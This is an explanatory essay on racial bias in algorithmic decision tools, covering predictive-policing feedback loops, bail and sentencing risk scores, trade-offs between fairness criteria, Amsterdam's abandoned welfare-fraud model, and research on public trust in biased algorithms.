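Suppose the East and West districts of a city each have 100 crimes a month. Police record 20 of a district's crimes with ordinary patrols and 40 with extra patrols. Every month, the extra patrols go to the district with more recorded crime so far. The records start at 55 crimes in East and 50 in West, a difference that could easily be chance.

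| | Recorded in East | Recorded in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 50 | 52% |
| After 1 month | 95 | 70 | 58% |
| After 2 months | 135 | 90 | 60% |
| After 3 months | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| After 6 months | 295 | 170 | 63% |

The extra patrols never go to West. After six months, the gap in recorded crimes has grown from five to 125, although the two districts have had the same amount of crime throughout. If the department checked the forecasts against its own records, it would find the forecasts right every month.

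Dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime would stop the gap from growing but wouldn't close it. Suppose East has 60% of the records, so it gets six of the city's ten patrols, and each patrol records ten crimes a month. East's patrols then record 60 crimes a month and West's record 40, so East's share stays at 60%. The department never learns that the districts are alike.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this problem in Oakland, California. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, on the city's police records of drug crime for every day of 2011. To estimate actual drug use, they combined a national health survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equal across races. But if police had gone where the algorithm sent them, they would have targeted Black people at about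 twice the rate of White people.

In that first simulation, patrols did not affect the records. In a second one, the researchers added 20% to recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police. The forecast for the targeted areas then exceeded the forecast for everywhere else by a growing margin.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it used more objective data because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the study used drug crime because surveys provide an independent measure of it, and that the second simulation does not depend on where drug use really occurs. Both points are reasonable. The Oakland study shows what the algorithm would do with records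 that depend heavily on patrols, but it does not show that PredPol's customers had the same problem with crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

### Breaking the loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to work out when feedback loops form. The model has one officer, two districts, and an urn of balls that represent recorded crimes, red for one district and black for the other. Every day, the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

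If crime is equal in both districts, the urn settles at a random mix that, on average, equals the starting mix. If crime is even slightly unequal, the result is more extreme. When the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to District A and 11% of visits to District B, the model eventually sends all patrols to B, even though B has only 52% of the crime.

This happens because B has slightly more crime and also gets more visits, and both add to its recorded crime. Suppose the department bases each period's patrols only on the previous period's records. B's share of patrols then rises from 50% to 52.4%, 54.8% and 57.1%, and reaches 90% after about 23 periods. The shift is far slower if the department keeps all its old records, because each new crime makes less difference to the total. A department might well replace its software before patrols came close to the proof's final result. Patrols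 shift faster when the districts' crime rates differ more. One simulation used estimated drug use in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, and gradually removed old records. All patrols ended up in one area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

Ensign and colleagues' correction leaves some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the data, with a larger share left out for districts that police visit more often. Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to District A and 100 to District B, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records would show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, as survey researchers do with groups they have oversampled. In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close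 to the right proportions without changing the forecasting software.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the police happen to be. Let *x* be the share of patrols that go to District A, λ the crime rate in each district, and *w*ᵣ and *w*𝒹 the weights on reported and discovered crimes. The patrols settle where A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

*x* = λ_A(*w*ᵣ + *w*𝒹*x*) / [*w*ᵣ(λ_A + λ_B) + *w*𝒹(*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B)].

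Of the same two areas of Oakland, the busier one gets all the patrols if only crimes discovered by police count. It gets 78% if reported crimes have a tenth of the weight and 60% if they have half, which is close to the correct 57%. If crime is equal in both areas, any weight on reported crimes eventually brings the patrols back to an even split. Runaway loops are therefore mainly a danger for offenses that police find themselves, such as drug possession. But in simulations, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

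Both the model and the correction assume that records reflect crime accurately once an officer is in a district or a resident decides to call. If officers record twice as many crimes per visit in A as in B for the same amount of crime, the corrected system will send A twice as many patrols. The correction removes only the effect of where police go, so this label bias remains. The model also leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime. In a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jabri called the effects of predictive policing on crime and on racial gaps in arrests open questions.

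### Compared with human judgment

PredPol's founders defended their software with a study of Los Angeles. They found that the arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen where to patrol, according to The Markup (2021). This suggests that abandoning the software would not end the disparity. It is weaker evidence that the software is fair, because analysts often work from the same police records, so the same feedback loop could affect their choices.

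The argument is stronger when an algorithm could do better than people. Judges and employers have biases, and a lack of information can make those biases worse. Stevenson and Doleac cite studies in which employers who could not see applicants' criminal records hired fewer Black applicants, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. A score that gives a judge information about the individual defendant could reduce that kind of guessing.

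The best-known evidence for this view is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail decisions in New York City. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated letting it make the decisions. In the simulation, it could have cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jailed 42% fewer people without increasing crime, while also significantly reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The algorithm did better partly because judges often reacted to details that did not help predict behavior.

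Researchers running the simulation first have to address selective labels, the problem that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. New York's near-random assignment of judges helps. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the first judge's 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the stricter judge released. Everyone in that comparison was released, so their outcomes are known. But the simulated system would also release some people whom judges had detained, and researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved.

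A harder problem is that the algorithm makes every decision in the simulation, while in real courts a judge sees the score and then decides. Judges in Virginia followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid incarceration, and the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found that public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not detectably fall. It also found that if judges had followed the recommendations strictly, incarceration would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences.

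Stevenson and Doleac think simulations like the New York one overestimate how many mistakes judges make. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high score may know the risk but consider jail too harsh for someone that age, and the simulation counts this as a bad prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues recognize that judges may care about more than overall crime, including racial equity, and they checked that their algorithm also reduced violent crime and the jailing of Black and Hispanic people. Leniency toward young people would be harder to reconcile with decisions based on risk, because young people are more likely to reoffend.

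However, Virginia's disappointing results may come partly from a weak score, so they are not a fair test of what a good algorithm could do. The score had an AUC of only 0.58, where guessing would give 0.50. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.70 in Broward County, although the defendants there were more varied, which makes ranking easier. Virginia's results also concern sentencing, where judges have more reasons to look beyond risk than they do when setting bail.

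The racial result in New York shows that the algorithm improved on the decisions of the city's judges, but not that it treated defendants equally. In Arnold and colleagues' audit, an algorithm trained on New York cases still recommended release more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Any racial bias in the city's arrest records would also affect the simulated results.

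A biased score can also make people's decisions less fair than they would be without it. In the hiring experiment, participants treated the groups about equally until they saw biased advice. To find out whether a score would improve its staff's decisions, an institution has to measure how they decide without it and then with it.

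## Can the bias be removed, and what does removing it cost?

Some corrections remove racial bias from a score and improve the decisions based on it. Others only move mistakes from one group to another, and a few leave every group worse off. The result depends mostly on whether the correction addresses the cause of the bias.

| Fault | What can help | What won't |
|---|---|---|
| The label misstates the outcome more for one group | A label closer to the outcome, such as illness instead of spending | A closer fit to the same label |
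| An input carries the label's error, as a neighborhood can when the label is arrest | Dropping that input | More inputs of the same kind |
| The same facts mean different things in different groups | Inputs that show which pattern applies, and enough data from each group | Leaving out race |
| One group's files contain too little information | New kinds of information about each person | Files on more people |
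| Outcomes are missing for people a judge detained or a lender refused | Near-random assignment of cases, or a small experiment | More records of the same kind |
| Scores are sound, but groups differ in risk | Separate thresholds or training constraints, which redistribute the errors | Leaving out race |

When the scores are sound and the groups differ only in risk, there is no statistical fault to repair. A developer can still bring the error rates closer together, either by setting a different threshold for each group or by training the model under a constraint that keeps the racial gap in error rates below a chosen level. Developers can use both methods without finding out what caused the gap, which makes the methods convenient but easy to misuse.

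### Setting thresholds to equalize error rates

The standard method for setting thresholds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their main criterion, *equalized odds*, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If *Ŷ* = 1 means a flag, *Y* is the outcome and *A* is the group, then

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

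A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people who have the favorable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group. For a score that flags likely defaulters, this means equal false positive rates across groups.

The method changes how an institution turns the model's scores into decisions and leaves the model itself unchanged. A lender whose score predicts default less well for Group B than for Group A would start by calculating each group's error rates at a range of thresholds.

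| Flag everyone above | Group A, false positive rate | Group A, false negative rate | Group B, false positive rate | Group B, false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| 60 | 10% | 45% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 | 40% | 10% | 55% | 20% |

With a single threshold of 50, the lender wrongly refuses 20% of the creditworthy applicants in Group A and 30% of those in Group B. It can give both groups equal opportunity by raising Group B's threshold to 60, which lowers that group's false positive rate to 20%. But it then misses half of the defaulters in Group B, compared with a fifth of those in Group A.

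Equalized odds also requires the false negative rates to match, and no pair of thresholds can equalize both error rates here. Wherever the two groups have the same false positive rate, the lender catches more of Group A's defaulters. The lender can't use this score to predict Group B's defaults any better, so it has to make worse use of the score for Group A. It refuses everyone in Group A above 80, approves everyone below 30, and flips a coin for everyone in between. This is the same as using a threshold of 80 half the time and 30 the other half. Group A's error rates then match Group B's, with a false positive rate of 20% (the average of 0% and 40%) and a false negative rate of 50% (the average of 90% and 10%).

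Under equalized odds, a tool can therefore perform no better for any group than for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender loses money on missed defaults until it collects better data about Group B. That incentive is weaker for a court, because crime victims would bear much of the harm from its mistakes. The coin flips also do nothing for Group B, whose decisions are the same as under equal opportunity, and a lender would struggle to justify the coin flips to an applicant it had refused.

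Hardt and colleagues also prove that tests like theirs, which use only scores, outcomes and group membership, cannot always distinguish a score that uses race from one that doesn't. They imagine one score that combines a person's financial activity with their race, and another that uses only income, in a world where income alone determines who repays. Many people would object only to the first, but scores, outcomes and group membership can be related in exactly the same way in both cases. Equalizing the error rates might therefore undo racial profiling, or it might adjust an accurate forecast by race.

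### When equal error rates leave patients worse off

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equalizing error rates because it requires treating people with the same risk differently. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 adults in a US health survey, using age, body mass index and race. Earlier research suggested that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. Screening at that threshold would miss 1.7% of White people with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian people with it. Making both rates 0.7% would require a threshold of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would then miss screening that the earlier research suggests would benefit them.

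A threshold of 1.5% implies that finding one case is worth screening about 67 people (1/0.015). Suppose 1,000 Asian patients each have a 2% risk. Screening all 1,000 would find 20 cases, which are worth 1,333 screenings. The equalized policy doesn't screen them, so they lose a net benefit worth 333 screenings. Suppose 1,000 White patients each have a 1% risk. Screening all 1,000 would find ten cases, which are worth only 667 screenings. The policy does screen them, for a net loss of 333 screenings. Equalizing the error rates therefore leaves both groups worse off.

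Leaving race out of the model causes similar harm. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimates a risk of 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one whose expected costs exceed its benefits.

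A rule meant to promote equality could leave Black patients worse off in lung cancer screening. In their health review, Coots and colleagues calculate that bringing every group's false negative rate to about 15% would mean screening Hispanic people above a risk of 1.1% and Black people above 2.3%, instead of everyone above 2%. Some Black people who would benefit from screening would no longer get it, even though Black men have the highest lung cancer rate of any group of men in the United States.

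This argument is convincing for screening, but it depends on accurate risk estimates, a sound label, and harms and benefits that are similar for everyone. The initial gap in the diabetes example was also tiny, so few people would have insisted on closing it. In court, a flag usually harms the person it identifies. A higher threshold for Black defendants would benefit some of them by keeping them out of jail. The harm would fall on the victims of any additional crimes, some of whom would probably also be Black.

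When there isn't enough help for everyone, even perfect risk estimates don't settle who should get it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that gives people free rides to court, since a missed hearing can lead to jail. As in Boston, Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the city could get 730 more people to court if it gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents, or 710 if it gave them half. Data alone can't determine whether the more equal split is worth 20 fewer court appearances.

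### Accuracy at predicting what?

Most estimates of how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints in criminal justice use arrests to measure accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrests are the wrong measure. If arrests exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend, a fairness constraint could make a model worse at predicting arrests but no worse, and perhaps better, at predicting crime.

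Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' findings support this logic, but the constraint has to move the scores in the right direction by about the right amount. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could overcorrect, but argue that it does not reduce public safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests. That bias is probably large for drug crimes. Victims' accounts suggest it is much smaller for serious violence, although the researchers dispute that Black people commit more violent crime. The same correction could therefore be too small for drug crimes and too large for serious violence.

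To test what is lost by removing the bias, the researchers trained models on data from Broward County with and without constraints, and compared the predictions with later arrests. The constraints were equalized odds and *demographic parity*, which requires the model to flag an equal share of each group. The table restates the researchers' counts as flags for high risk and pairs each constrained model with its own unconstrained model.

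| Model | Black defendants flagged (of 621) | Others flagged (of 623) | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 218 | 82 | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 9 | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Ordinary, second run | 296 | 135 | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Equalized odds | 156 | 63 | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The demographic parity model flags the groups at similar rates because it flags almost nobody. A court could get nearly the same result by not using the score, so this model is poor evidence that a score can be made fair without losing much of its usefulness.

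The equalized odds model supports the researchers' argument better, even when its predictions are judged against arrests. The false positive rate fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The false negative rates remained far apart, at 51% and 72%, so the model only partly achieved equalized odds. Accuracy barely changed because 102 fewer false alarms nearly offset 110 more missed arrests. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how a court weighs the two errors, which count equally in the accuracy figure.

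The yardstick argument is stronger for an earlier mortgage study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, which the article summarizes. Their model learned from lenders' past decisions, which the researchers had found to be biased, and they measured its accuracy by how well it agreed with those decisions. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and lowered its accuracy for Black applicants by almost 15 percentage points. Because the study did not measure repayment, this drop does not show whether the additional borrowers would repay their loans.

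### Can race cause a higher score?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, with other recorded factors held constant. They used three methods. The first gives more weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their racial group, so that the groups resemble each other on average. The second matches similar people and discards those without a match. The third, a "causal forest", repeatedly divides people into small groups with similar characteristics and compares scores within them.

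The researchers describe the result as the causal effect of race, which is a difficult idea. In a drug trial, researchers can give some patients the drug and others a placebo, but nobody can change a defendant's race and leave the rest of their life the same. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues doubt that such a comparison can be defined precisely. Changing only the race entered on the form would have no effect, because COMPAS doesn't use it. The methods instead measure how much higher Black people's scores are than those of other people with the same recorded characteristics. How to interpret that gap depends on which characteristics the researchers recorded.

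The researchers write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, which include birth year, sex, marital status and custody status, contain no prior arrests or convictions. Black defendants' longer records therefore probably explain part of the 12% to 19%, although biased policing may have lengthened those records. The researchers also adjusted for the recommended level of supervision, which could hide some of the gap because that level presumably depends partly on the score. ProPublica found a gap even after adjusting for prior crimes, so these problems cast more doubt on the gap's size than on its existence.

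The article's other main finding is that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. In ProPublica's file, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. In the predictions of a model trained on that file, they were 2.66 times as likely. But the file contains the scores COMPAS gave to people in Broward County, not the records used to build COMPAS. A model trained on those scores learns to imitate COMPAS, so the comparison can't separate bias in the original arrest records from bias that COMPAS added.

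A model that imitates COMPAS may be more unequal than COMPAS simply because it turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose COMPAS gave high scores to 60% of people with one set of characteristics and 40% of people with another. A model that sees only those characteristics makes the fewest errors by predicting a high score for everyone in the first set and nobody in the second. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 100 even if every original score were fair. This is a good reason to be careful with yes-or-no predictions, but it isn't evidence about bias in arrests.

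### Equally accurate models with different racial gaps

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make an argument in the article that doesn't depend on these estimates. They quote Emily Black and her co-authors, who write that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy" for a prediction problem. Two such models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people.

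Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people will not default on a loan. One model wrongly flags 70 of the Black people and 30 of the White people as likely to default, and another wrongly flags 50 of each. If both models miss the same number of defaulters, they are equally accurate, but the first has false positive rates of 14% for Black people and 6% for White people, while the second has a rate of 10% for both. A developer who stopped at the first model would have accepted a racial gap without gaining any accuracy.

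The equalized odds model in Broward County was almost as accurate as the ordinary one and had a much smaller gap in false positives. In New York, Arnold and colleagues removed their model's racial gap with only a slight loss of accuracy. These results are a good reason to search for a better model, but they fall well short of proving that one "almost always" exists. The impossibility theorems still limit which measures can be equal at once, but a model in use may have larger gaps than the theorems require.

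Black and her co-authors want companies to have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. But a developer who tries hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap may pick one whose gap is small only by chance in the test data. The gap could then return when the model scores new applicants.

### Amsterdam's fair fraud model

In Amsterdam, a corrected model developed new gaps when the city applied it to new applicants. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. Investigators can request bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share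 of applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam's officials had reason to be cautious after a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The city consulted outside experts, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. Smart Check used 15 other facts, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. The city tested for bias by nationality, not race.

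The training data had serious weaknesses, described in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that sent the city tests to run on its confidential data. The model learned from past investigations, using an "investigation-worthy" label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the actual population.

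The first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants looked different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In a trial on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were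 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people.

The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose investigators had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. A developer can bring both shares to 50% by counting each marked non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, and swapping those weights for Western cases. The model is then less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as warning signs.

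This removed most of the gap by nationality, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that disparity widened.

### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. (*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives the pilot's dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August.) An enforcement employee checked each flag before any full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the application.

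The model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The city had trained the model on data in which most cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The weights may have suited the earlier applicants but overcorrected for those in 2023. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

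In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It shelved the project altogether in the fall of 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

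### Was stopping the right decision?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

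Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned before the pilot that balancing the data by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighborhoods. He also questioned whether a government should use past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the project. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

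Berkers is right that stopping the pilot didn't make the system fair. But the pilot gave the city no good reason to prefer the model, which led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. The city's chosen measure couldn't protect applicants from this, because two groups can have equal shares of needless investigations while both shares rise. De Koning's extra year might have fixed the threshold, but it would not have resolved the council's objection to investigating people this way at all.

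### What needs a choice of values

Some of Smart Check's faults had technical fixes. The city could have raised the threshold, defined "investigation-worthy" more clearly and tested the corrected model on more applicants before using it. In general, developers can replace a bad label when a better one exists, collect more useful information about a poorly served group, estimate missing outcomes, and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. These repairs can improve decisions without making any group worse off. When no better label exists, as with most crime, developers can only reduce the error and disclose what remains.

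Calculation can't determine how many needless investigations are worth one detected error, whether a more equal distribution of rides is worth 20 missed hearings, or whether greater harm from detention justifies a higher threshold for Black defendants. Elected officials or courts have to answer those questions, preferably after consulting the people a score will affect.

They also have to decide what a score is for. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It could have the same flaws as Smart Check, including unequal error rates, but someone flagged by mistake might get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

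## Does learning of racial disparities make people trust algorithms less?

Learning of racial disparities usually lowers the trust people say they have in an algorithm. In experiments, people who read that an algorithm discriminates mostly say they don't trust it, and people trust a fairer algorithm more. But the effect depends on whom the algorithm harms, on the race and politics of the person judging it, and on how biased that person expects a human decision-maker to be. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical systems, so it is better evidence of attitudes than of behavior.

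### Trust and reliance

People trust a system when they accept being affected by its decisions because they believe it is competent and fair. They rely on it when they act on its output, whether or not they believe this. A welfare applicant who distrusts the city's algorithm may still apply because she needs the money. A recruiter may follow a ranking he suspects of bias because he has 400 résumés to read.

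Trust in an algorithm combines the belief that its predictions are accurate with the belief that its use is fair, and a person can hold one without the other. A patient could accept the hospital algorithm's spending forecasts and still object to their use in choosing who got extra care. Surveys often don't separate the two beliefs, because they ask whether people trust a system to make good decisions, which could mean accurate ones, fair ones or both.

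### How a disparity could lead to distrust

Learning of a disparity might lower a person's trust for several reasons. Most simply, someone who hears about COMPAS's false positives may conclude that it predicts badly for everyone. Others may think the tool predicts well enough but treats people unjustly. Some may feel threatened because the mistakes fall on people like them. And some may mind most that they can't challenge a decision or see how the system reached it.

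These explanations lead to different predictions. If people lose trust only because they doubt the algorithm's competence, Black and White people should lose about the same amount. If they lose trust mainly because they feel threatened, the group that the errors harm should lose more. If they lose trust mainly because nobody can challenge a decision, a right of appeal should restore some of it.

Institutions may also increase distrust by promising neutrality. Professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that people who expect a fair machine and then experience unequal treatment may suspect that technical language is hiding discrimination.

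### Fair and unfair algorithms compared

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) directly tested whether bias lowers trust by showing some people a biased model and others a fairer one, using a chart designed to be easy to understand. People who saw the fairer model perceived less bias and trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations more, a moderate effect. If trust follows a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen person who saw the fairer model would report more trust than one who saw the biased model about 62% of the time.

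People also broadly agree that discriminatory algorithms are bad. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group, and others read about one that favored groups that employers or courts had favored in the past. Participants rated the first positively and the second negatively, regardless of their own race, gender or politics.

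### A hiring algorithm that marks down Black applicants

*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues), looked more closely at trust. In this experiment, they told 716 Americans, about half of them White, that a company used an algorithm to screen job applicants and that an investigation had found it gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications.

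On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the algorithm an average of −1.41 for the fairness of its results and −1.40 for trust. They also tended to agree that the company should change it or stop using it. The experiment included no fair algorithm for comparison, so it can't show how much of the distrust came from the discrimination and how much from a general dislike of hiring algorithms. It also can't separate trust from fairness very well. Answers to the two sets of questions correlated at 0.83, and one of the two trust questions asked about relying on the algorithm.

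The researchers then tested whether explaining how the algorithm learned would change people's opinions of it. Some participants read that it had learned from past human decisions, and others also read that it could repeat the biases in them. The explanations increased people's belief that algorithms perpetuate bias, but had no significant overall effect on trust or perceived fairness. Learning where the bias came from may have given participants little further reason to distrust the algorithm because they already knew it discriminated.

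Before reading the story, half of the participants also read about employers' long history of rejecting Black applicants. White participants reacted differently from the others. The table shows average trust, calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Did not read about past discrimination | Read about past discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | −1.27 | −1.55 |
| All other participants | −1.48 | −1.29 |

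Trust fell among White participants and rose among the others. Neither change by itself is clearly distinguishable from chance, but the difference between them is statistically significant. The results for fairness are stronger. Participants who weren't White rated the algorithm's results as significantly fairer after reading about past discrimination, and they agreed less that the company should stop using it.

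Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of human prejudice makes even a biased algorithm look objective by comparison. That would explain why people who expect prejudice from employers might react more favorably. The result doesn't show how Black people in particular respond, since only 127 of the 344 participants in the second group identified as Black, and the algorithm in the story did not discriminate against the rest. The researchers report that their main findings held within narrower racial groups, but those groups were small.

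### Losing out to a friend

Participants in that experiment judged harm to strangers. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to imagine harm to themselves or a friend. Each participant thought of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. They then read nine stories in which both used the same automated system and one got a worse result, such as a loan with a higher interest rate. A coin-flip assignment determined whether the participant or the friend got the worse result in all nine stories. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

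| | Friend gets the worse result | Participant gets the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| People of color | 2.89 | 2.49 |
| White people | 2.57 | 2.84 |

People of color trusted the system less when it disadvantaged them, as expected if they felt threatened. But White participants trusted it more when it disadvantaged them, which self-interest can't explain.

The stories never said that race had caused the result, so participants had to decide whether they were reading about discrimination. A White participant who gets a worse loan than a Black friend may attribute it to something in the application, but may recognize discrimination when the friend gets the worse loan. Consistent with this, White participants thought the result was less likely to happen in everyday life when they lost out themselves (3.5 compared with 4.3 on the same scale), and they were less inclined to call it questionable.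 So the distrust seems to depend partly on whether a disparity fits what people know about discrimination.

Self-interest still matters in other settings. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that how fair people find an AI decision varies with whether it favors them.

Suspicion of bias doesn't always reduce trust. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), people took part in a job interview with an AI that appeared on screen as a person. When the AI's apparent race differed from theirs, they agreed somewhat more that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (2.19 on average, compared with 1.82 when the races matched). Trust was about 5.5 in both cases. Both bias ratings were low, so the suspicion may have been too weak to reduce trust.

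### Less anger at a machine

People get less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because of how it rated applications. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others read that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the person and 61 for the algorithm.

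Motive seems to explain the gap in outrage. Participants thought the specialist was more prejudiced than the algorithm (75 compared with 59), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap. They were also more outraged at the algorithm when male programmers at a company known for sexism had built it. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers recruited more, for a final sample of 770. This is a reason for caution about the result on its own, but five further experiments found the same pattern, including two about race with gaps of 0.80 and 0.39 standard deviations.

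People can be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible and still distrust the algorithm, just as they would distrust a faulty brake without thinking it prejudiced. But outrage affects what happens to the company. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and they warn that people may become less willing to act together against systemic discrimination.

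People may also fail to notice disparities. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which participants recognized racial and gender disparities less readily in algorithmic decisions than in human ones, because they assumed that algorithms were fair. Someone who assumes this could keep trusting a biased system even after seeing its results.

### People who depend on the decision

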